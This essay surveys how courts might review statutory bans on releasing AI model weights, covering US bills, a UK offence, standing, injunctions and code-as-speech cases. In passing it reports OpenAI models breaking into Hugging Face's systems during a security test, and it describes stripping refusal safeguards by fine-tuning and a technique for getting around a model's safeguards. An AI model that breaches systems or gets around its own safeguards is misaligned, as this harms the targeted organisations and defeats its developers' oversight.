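# Judicial review of statutory bans on releasing AI model weights

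## What a ban on releasing model weights is and how courts review statutes

A ban on releasing AI model weights is a law that forbids people to publish them or requires the government's permission first. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has the files containing them can run the model. Some developers, such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, have put theirs online for anyone to download, while others keep the files on their own servers and sell access to the models. Supporters of restrictions fear that a capable enough model would help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and that nobody could withdraw it once its weights were public. Opponents point to the research and competition that open models make possible. In the United States, many of them also argue that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment.

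No country appears to have a general ban on releasing model weights in force, so no court has ruled on one. There are bills in the US Congress, a narrow criminal offence in Britain, and many older cases about restrictions on publishing other things, including computer code. How a court would treat a ban depends first on exactly what it forbids, and the proposals differ considerably on this.

### Weights and open-weight release

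A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called weights. The program specifies a sequence of multiplications and additions, and the weights determine the output. When someone types a question into a chatbot, a computer turns the text into numbers, runs them through the arithmetic and converts the result back into words, one piece at a time.

Training sets the weights. A computer starts with more or less random values, compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Engineers choose the data and the method, but nobody picks the individual weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that set off a political argument in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

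The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter that is adjusted during training and helps determine how a model turns input into output. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from June, goes further and defines the AI model as the set of weights, so under that definition a person who posts the weights has posted the model.

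Open-weight release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish it from open-source release, which traditionally also includes the code and data. Users who have only the weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch.

Users gain independence from the developer, and an incident in July 2026 shows why some of them value it. During a security test that went wrong, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to analyse the intrusion with a leading commercial model, but that meant feeding it real attack commands, and the safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. As Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai.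 Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so it did not have to send sensitive data elsewhere, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that usually takes days.

This independence also lets users remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but the refusals depend on the weights, which anyone who has a copy can change. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal, and add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

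Publication is also irreversible. A company that serves a model from its own computers can close an abusive account, repair a fault or switch the model off, but it cannot do any of this to copies that other people have downloaded. Licence terms help little. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway. Proposals for a ban try to stop release before it happens mainly because a fine imposed afterwards may deter the next publisher but cannot recover the copies. American courts are especially wary of laws that stop publication in advance, which makes such a ban harder to defend.

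The fact that a release cannot be undone does not by itself show that it is dangerous, since most of what people publish cannot be undone either. Özcan and colleagues conceded in mid-2025 that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had occurred, though they thought waiting for it would be a serious mistake.

### Five forms a ban can take

A flat ban above a compute threshold would forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model whose training took more than a fixed amount of computation. Drafters tend to set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The leading federal bills of 2026 use such thresholds to decide whom they cover and do not forbid release on that ground alone, so a flat ban remains hypothetical. It would be easy to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much computation a model will need before training starts. But computation is only an indirect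 measure of danger, so the ban would cover a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by requiring an official to review the threshold every two years. The official may raise the threshold but not lower it.

A capability-based ban applies to models that can do certain dangerous things, regardless of how much computation went into training them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, takes this form. A capability-based ban fits the feared harm more closely than a compute threshold does, but someone has to test for the capability, and developers and officials may disagree about how to interpret the results.

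A licensing rule bars anyone from releasing a model, or a model above some size, until an official approves it. The Sanders-Casar bill also contains one. China already has a similar rule. According to Just Security, developers there must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the state's content controls before offering it to the public.

A ban based on country of origin would apply to models from, say, Chinese companies, whatever the models' size or abilities. US officials discussed several versions in July 2026. Since Congress cannot easily punish a company in Beijing for uploading model weights, such a ban would in practice restrict the Americans who download, host or build on the model.

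In Britain, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a new offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It is now a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a file of weights. Someone who fine-tunes an image model for this purpose and posts the result commits the offence both by adapting the model and by supplying it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

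The wording seems not to cover a general-purpose image model that someone else might misuse, because nobody made or adapted that model for the forbidden use. People have a defence if they received the file unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Other defences cover criminal investigations and the work of the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator. An internet service that stores users' files is protected if it did not know what a file was and promptly removed it or disabled access on finding out. A site like Hugging Face would presumably rely on that provision.

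The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but this offence was still not in force in late July, when the official text labelled it "prospective". Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences* describes many of the Act's offences as waiting for commencement regulations. Section 72 covers England and Wales, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the offence as also covering Scotland and Northern Ireland. A separate offence in section 99 targets "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images of real people, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*.

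### The American bills

California came close to a broader law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol and keep the ability to shut down the copies under their control. They could not have made a model available to the public if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill did not prohibit open weights as such. But developers have little control over what other people do with published weights, and much of the opposition came from people who expected the bill to make open release too risky.

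Both houses of the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. A year later he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not forbid them from releasing model weights.

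The most drastic federal proposal is the Sanders-Casar bill, unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit "artificial superintelligence" and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to give real help ("uplift") in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

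The prohibition covers developing, acquiring and distributing such systems, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* from Tom's Guide. Distribution would naturally include posting weights on a public website, and downloading them might count as acquiring the system.

Published descriptions of the bill word its central definition differently. In a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition quoted in the Common Dreams article *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, and does not mention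 modification. Anyone who downloads a model can modify it, so a definition that includes systems that could easily be modified to meet the threshold would cover more open models.

Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. The bill has little chance in the present Congress, which Republicans control. The Los Angeles Times gave it "long odds" in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and the bill was still in committee in November.

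The FRONTIER Act is a narrower bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It is numbered H.R. 9925 and is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act*. Most of the bill concerns disclosure, audits and outside assessment. It does not generally prohibit open weights, but its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying", so publishing weights is deployment. Releasing a model weight can also require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

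Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a release by suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several causes, such as help with a weapon that is not publicly available, or a model escaping its developer's control. Information already public in similar form does not count towards the risk, unless its only public source is another AI model of the same general kind. That exception will matter in any dispute over how much danger a new release adds to what people can already download.

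The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary finds there is no time. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it on new findings. A developer could challenge a final order only in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and generally could not challenge a provisional order until a final one followed. The bill still allows claims that the scheme itself is unconstitutional. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

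An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would also cover models that any of them make by altering the original weights. It would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights, so for an open-weight model the power is useful mainly before publication.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill with the same two thresholds. The government could block a model that imminently threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Business Times, in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, lists the qualifying threats as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order the suspension,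 according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Under the House's FRONTIER Act, an official would act first and a court would review the decision later. Courts have long considered that difference important when the government wants to stop a publication. The draft is only a proposal to legislators, and The News International notes that Anthropic is one of the firms it would regulate.

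Another proposal, Senate bill S. 2938, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket's summary.

### The July 2026 argument over Chinese models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. The model scored near the top of industry rankings and was much cheaper than comparable American models. Before the weights were released, senior US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of American models. Uren reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Americans need a licence to trade in controlled goods and technology with foreign organisations on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register. Moonshot denied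 the accusation. According to Uren, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain the model's performance, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the impact of distillation was overstated.

The idea of a ban predated Kimi K3. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List in 2025 and had circulated draft rules that used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. The White House had considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these plans, but some of those officials had left by the summer of 2026. Another option in the July debate,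 according to Just Security, was to declare a national emergency and restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models.

Industry mostly resisted restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, signed a letter urging the administration not to impose them. Anthropic, which did not sign, said it opposed a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wanted measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states and safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The Just Security article argues for making such testing a condition of market access, whatever the model's country of origin. The Chinese government was reportedly considering limiting exports of Chinese companies' open models, so the supply might have shrunk even without an American ban.

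Nearly all the American options were executive measures, and none amounted to a general ban on publishing weights. Such a ban was still hypothetical on 4 November, when *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) opened by asking what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive statute in the field, puts duties on developers of powerful models but does not generally prohibit open release. Britain has legislated an image-generator offence, but it covers only a small fraction of published models.

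### What judicial review is

Judicial review here means a court's examination of whether a law is compatible with a constitution or a rights instrument, though British lawyers more often use the phrase for challenges to government decisions. Judges can review a ban only when someone brings a case before them, such as a developer who wants to publish weights or a person charged under the ban. In the United States, a federal case normally starts with a single trial judge, moves to an appeals court, and reaches the Supreme Court only if the justices choose to hear it. A judge who finds the law unconstitutional can order officials not to enforce it. The legislature decides whether the ban is wise, although arguments about necessity and evidence often overlap with arguments about wisdom.

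American courts review laws at three main levels of strictness. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Under rational basis review, the law stands if there is any conceivable legitimate reason for it.

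The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. For example, a statute might ban releasing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under rational basis review, the ban would survive if legislators could reasonably think that larger models are more dangerous. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to explain why testing before release, or banning only the models that fail the tests, would not be enough. Much of the legal argument over open weights is therefore about which level applies.

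European and Canadian courts mostly use proportionality instead, which requires a restriction to pursue a legitimate aim by suitable means, go no further than necessary, and strike a fair balance between the aim and the right. Their powers differ. Canadian courts can declare a statute to be of no force, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul EU legislation. A British court can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights, which leaves the Act in force until Parliament changes it. The European Court of Human Rights can find that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, but it cannot repeal the state's law.

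A president could also impose a ban by executive order. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and it needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution. A challenger can therefore also argue that the president had no authority to issue the order, before the court considers free speech. A challenger can make the same argument against an agency's order, such as the export-control restrictions that led Anthropic to halt access to two models in June 2026.

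Executive orders are also easier to undo. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety set reporting requirements for advanced developers, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. An executive order also has no legislative record. Congress may have held no hearings and made no findings on the subject, so the government could not argue that the court should defer because Congress weighed the evidence carefully.

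## Who can sue, and what happens while the case is pending

A developer who objects to a ban can publish the weights anyway and raise the Constitution as a defence if prosecutors bring charges. Few would risk that under a law like the Sanders-Casar bill, which has a 20-year maximum sentence. The usual alternative is to sue the officials who would enforce the ban and ask a judge to declare it unconstitutional before anyone breaks it. The challenger must also decide whether to attack the whole statute or only its application to a particular model, and whether to ask the judge to suspend enforcement during the case. Suspension matters because a model can become obsolete within months, long before a court decides a constitutional case that can take years.

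### Standing to sue before anyone breaks the law

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), this means the plaintiff must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the challenged action caused and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy.

A credible threat of prosecution can be enough of an injury to let someone sue. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), an anti-abortion group challenged an Ohio law that made it a crime to knowingly make false statements about candidates. The group wanted to repeat its claims about a congressman's voting record. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit go ahead because the group intended to do something that the Constitution arguably protected and the statute arguably prohibited, and the threat of enforcement was credible. The group did not have to admit that its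 claims were false. By the same logic, a developer could challenge a capability-based ban without conceding that its model was dangerous.

The strongest plaintiff would be a developer that has finished a model and plans to release it under a ban that plainly covers it. Coverage is easy to prove under a compute threshold but harder under a prohibition on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", because government lawyers could argue that the model falls outside the ban and the developer has nothing to fear. A start-up that merely hopes to train a covered model one day would probably lack standing to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts lacked standing, because the injury depended on a chain of guesses about what officials would do.

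Organizations that host models could sue if the ban covered distribution. The nearest precedent is *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), in which booksellers challenged a law against displaying sexual material where children could see it. The Supreme Court let them sue before any prosecution because they had to either make costly changes to their shops or risk punishment. The Court also let them argue that the law violated their customers' rights. A company like Hugging Face could make similar arguments, and it might be more willing to sue than a developer that depends on government contracts.

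Researchers who fine-tune a model and want to publish the result are in much the same position as the original developer, because posting the altered weights is also a release. To sue, they would need to identify a particular project. A general wish to build on future models would look too speculative, like the fears of surveillance in *Clapper*.

Users have the most difficulty establishing standing. In a summer 2026 post quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball asked who "outside the labs" had standing to bring First Amendment suits over AI. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about federal pressure on social media companies to remove posts, some plaintiffs argued that they had a right to hear what other people would have posted. The Supreme Court replied that a listener needs a concrete and specific connection to the speaker, because otherwise almost anyone could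 sue over the censorship of anyone else. A company that has built its product on one developer's models is better placed to show that connection than a member of the public who would like to try the next model. Both would also have to show that the developer would publish the weights if the ban were struck down, so neither could sue over models that developers intend to keep private.

### Foreign developers and American recipients

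If a ban targets Chinese models, their publisher may have no First Amendment rights to assert. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) concerned a law that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS. The Supreme Court had already held that the government could not impose this condition on American groups. It now held that their foreign affiliates could not claim the same protection, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The Court treated each separately incorporated organisation as a separate legal person, so an American subsidiary of a Chinese laboratory could assert its own rights, but its parent could not rely on them.

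Foreign companies can still sue under ordinary statutes. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., suspended the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi's designation as a Chinese military company because the Defense Department had not adequately justified it. That kind of claim can challenge an agency's decision but not a ban that Congress itself enacted.

Americans who want the weights may have a better constitutional claim. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a statute that required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the statute because it burdened the addressee's First Amendment rights, regardless of the foreign sender's rights. An American who wanted to download Kimi K3 could cite *Lamont* against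 a law that made downloading it a crime. The threat of prosecution would also give that person the personal stake that the listeners in *Murthy* lacked.

Lamont was trying to receive a political magazine, and the right to receive speech helps someone seeking model weights only if weights count as speech. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court accepted that American professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person, yet it upheld the government's refusal to admit him because officials had given a legitimate reason. The government would probably cite *Mandel* to argue that courts should defer when a restriction concerns foreigners and national security. But Lamont challenged a restriction on information reaching someone already in the country, which is much closer to a ban on downloads.

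### Challenging the whole statute

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) shows how difficult it has become for a challenger to have a statutory ban struck down in full, even when the speech claim is strong. NetChoice, a trade association, challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could moderate posts. Most of the justices thought that a platform's choices about what to show in a feed such as Facebook's were expressive. But the Court set aside both appeals courts' decisions, including the one in NetChoice's favour, because neither court had considered the laws' full range of applications.

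Under *Moody*, a court must first determine what activities a law covers and who carries them out. It must then decide which applications violate the First Amendment. The challenger wins only if those applications are substantial relative to the law's legitimate ones. The lower courts had focused on news feeds and hardly asked whether the laws also applied to direct messages, online marketplaces or payment services, where the analysis might differ.

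A weights ban could cover a similar variety of things. A threshold of 10^26 operations might apply to a chatbot, a video generator and a system that designs proteins. "Release" could mean posting a file publicly, selling a copy to a bank under a confidentiality agreement or giving one to a foreign army. A court that thought the First Amendment protected a university's publication of a language model might still see nothing expressive in the sale to the bank. The Sanders-Casar bill would be even harder to challenge as a whole, because it also prohibits developing and acquiring the systems, and a court would have to weigh those applications too.

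Under an established exception, a publisher may challenge a licensing law on its face, without first applying for a permit, if the law gives officials too much discretion over speech. In other cases, a developer would do better to bring an as-applied challenge with evidence about one model and one planned release. In light of a 2026 Third Circuit decision on gun files, the developer should also plead facts showing that its weights are expressive.

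A successful as-applied challenge protects only the plaintiff. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges have also had little power to issue injunctions that protect people outside the case. These limits matter less than usual for open weights, because one lawful release makes the files available to everyone. But the government could still enforce a ban on downloading or hosting against other people, so a developer might want a hosting company and some users to join the suit.

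### Preliminary injunctions and irreversible publication

A preliminary injunction is an order that preserves or changes the parties' position until the court decides the case. Under the test set out in *The Right to Share Arms?*, the applicant must show a substantial likelihood of winning and a substantial threat of irreparable injury. The threatened injury must also outweigh the harm an injunction would do to the other side, and the order must not damage the public interest.

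The closest precedent is *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*, a case about files for making guns with a 3D printer. Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit, posted the files online. In 2013 the State Department demanded their removal, on the theory that posting them could amount to exporting weapons data without a licence. The group complied, then sued two years later and asked for a preliminary injunction. The trial judge refused because he thought the public interest in national security outweighed the group's interest in its constitutional rights. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld his decision by two votes to one.

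The majority compared the consequences of getting the interim decision wrong. If it refused an injunction and Defense Distributed later won, the group could publish after a delay. If it granted one and the government later won, foreigners would already have the files posted in the meantime, which would stay online indefinitely. The majority accepted that the group's constitutional rights might suffer temporarily but gave more weight to a possible permanent harm to national security.

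The court based its holding on the balance of harm and the public interest, and did not decide whether the gun files were protected speech. The National Law Review, which quotes the holding, calls the opinion "relatively limited." A government lawyer could cite the case to support delaying publication, but not to show that gun files or model weights fall outside the First Amendment.

Judge Edith Jones, in dissent, thought the majority could not weigh the harms properly without asking whether the restriction was lawful, because under Supreme Court precedent even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom is an irreparable injury. She regarded the government's demand as a prior restraint that was probably unconstitutional. In March 2017 the full court declined to rehear the case. Four judges dissented in *Defense Distributed v. United States*, objecting that without an injunction the group had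 been "effectively muzzled for over three years". They also quoted Justice Hugo Black's warning in the Pentagon Papers case that "security" was too vague a word to override the First Amendment. The parties settled in 2018, so the Fifth Circuit never decided the First Amendment question.

The majority's reasoning would help the government early in a challenge to a weights ban. Nobody can recall published weights, and the government could describe the developer's loss as only a delay. A judge could find the constitutional arguments strong and still refuse to allow publication before trial. If a judge granted an injunction, the government would ask for a stay before the injunction took effect, because the developer might need only a few hours to upload the files.

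A developer would have two good answers. First, delay would do more harm in AI than it did to Defense Distributed, because a gun design from 2013 still worked in 2016, while a model held back for three years would have lost most of its value. Second, publication may do little harm if people can already download something comparable. Copies of Defense Distributed's original files were also circulating in 2016, although the injunction would have let the group post new ones too. A developer with evidence about a specific model and the comparable models already available would have a more precise argument.

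Courts outside the Fifth Circuit need not follow its approach. The D.C. Circuit, which would hear appeals over final orders under the FRONTIER Act, said in *Pursuing America's Greatness v. FEC* (2016) that the likelihood of success often determines whether a court grants an injunction in a First Amendment case. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court kept in place an injunction against a law on sexual material online because the government had not shown that filtering software would be less effective. The government therefore has to justify a speech restriction even at the preliminary stage. But the material in *Ashcroft* could not help an enemy make a weapon, and courts may be more cautious when officials claim that the material at issue could.

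### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, American officials restricted access to two AI models, although these were hosted models rather than published weights. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring the company to keep both models from foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The complaint in a later lawsuit, described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, alleges that officials gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply.

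Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but they and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the technique made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Fable had written code to exploit a vulnerability in only one case, and every other model the company tested could do so too. Anthropic still added a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable returned the next day. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic no longer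 needed a licence.

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence, though news reports sometimes called it an executive order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several weaknesses in the letter's legal basis. The letter applied to all foreign nationals, but the regulation it cited is about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China. The letter also treated access to the models as an export. The department's rules count releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who sends Fable a question receives only the answer, not the weights.

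Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had a contract to use Fable 5. It filed *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States* in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. Some of Legion's software developers were Canadians working from Canada, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

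The usual weakness of a customer's suit is that someone other than the defendant cut off the service. Legion addressed this in its complaint by arguing that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed an order under threat of penalties. Legion called its injury "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could not recover competitive ground lost while the model was unavailable, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. A developer could use much the same argument to answer the Fifth Circuit's view that delay is only a temporary harm.

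According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion alleged that the order exceeded the authority granted by the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and that it violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. Legion also argued that the models were "informational materials", which the emergency powers statute shields from some controls. It asked the court to set the order aside and to issue a preliminary injunction.

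The Administrative Procedure Act claim faced a serious obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act largely exempts export-control decisions from that kind of review. FedEx, which had run into the same difficulty, argued in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020) that the export rules denied it due process and exceeded the department's authority. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2022. Legion would probably have had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers.

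No judge ruled on Legion's claims. Legion voluntarily dropped them after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

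Short orders can easily escape review in this way. Courts sometimes continue a case after an order ends if the dispute is likely to recur between the same parties and each order would end before a court could rule. Legion might have made that argument, though it would have had to show that it was likely to lose access again. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders would create a similar problem. A permanent statutory ban would leave courts plenty of time to rule.

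### Why a statute would be harder to challenge

Most of Legion's claims would be useless against an Act of Congress, because they concerned limits on the Commerce Department's authority that Congress could remove by statute. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that Congress do this by creating a narrow emergency power with written findings, time limits and judicial review. It warns that if courts apply the major questions doctrine to AI, clear authorisation from Congress may be the only durable basis for such restrictions. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic and political importance, and a statute that expressly banned the release of weights would provide that permission.

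Legion's argument about exports would not help someone who publishes weights either. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, whereas users of a hosted model never receive them. But according to the Harvard Law Review article, the export rules contain an exception for widely disseminated software. Officials relying on the present rules would have to explain why the exception did not cover open weights, though Congress could repeal it.

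Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon was also largely about how officials had behaved. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled against the government's attempt to exclude the company from federal work as a supply-chain risk. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, failed to give it proper notice and made an arbitrary decision. A general ban that Congress passed after public debate would not ordinarily raise those objections. But a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another statute in September, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

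A First Amendment claim would still be available if a statute replaced an agency's order, because Congress cannot authorise what the First Amendment forbids. If a court had held in a case about the order that publishing weights was protected speech, challengers could rely on that holding against the statute. The government could still argue that Congress had better evidence or had drafted a narrower restriction. Evidence about the models could also carry over. For example, Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce Fable's results would bear on whether a statutory ban on a similar model would prevent much harm.

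## Whether releasing model weights counts as speech

A plaintiff with standing must still show that a ban on releasing weights restricts speech. Lawyers distinguish between coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all, and protection, which is whether it makes the restriction unlawful. The First Amendment covers a protest march, for example, but a city can still keep the marchers out of a hospital entrance. If the First Amendment does not cover releasing weights, a ban would face only rational basis review, and the free-speech claim would almost certainly fail.

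Conduct can also count as speech. The Supreme Court has held that burning a flag in protest is expression, but it doesn't treat everything people do to make a point as speech, and the person claiming the right must show that the First Amendment applies. The Court has never decided when computer code counts as speech. The four leading federal appeals court decisions on that question all concern ordinary software or design files rather than AI models. In the most recent, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause of the Third Circuit reviewed the other three and found that they support the slogan "code is speech" less than its users assume.

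### The encryption and DVD cases

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and posting code on the internet could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Rozenshtein recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the State Department refused Bernstein permission to share either the source code or his academic paper about it. He sued, and the trial judge ruled that both were speech.

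In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. The panel distinguished source code, which people write and read in a programming language, from object code, the translated version that a computer runs. It had evidence that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. It therefore held that encryption source code was expressive, even though anyone could turn it into working software. The dissenting judge thought source code was a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

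The Ninth Circuit panel's opinion in *Bernstein* has no legal force because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The dispute ended before the rehearing. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares weights to object code and incorrectly states that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code. The original panel expressed no opinion on object code because the parties had given it no evidence of expressive uses.

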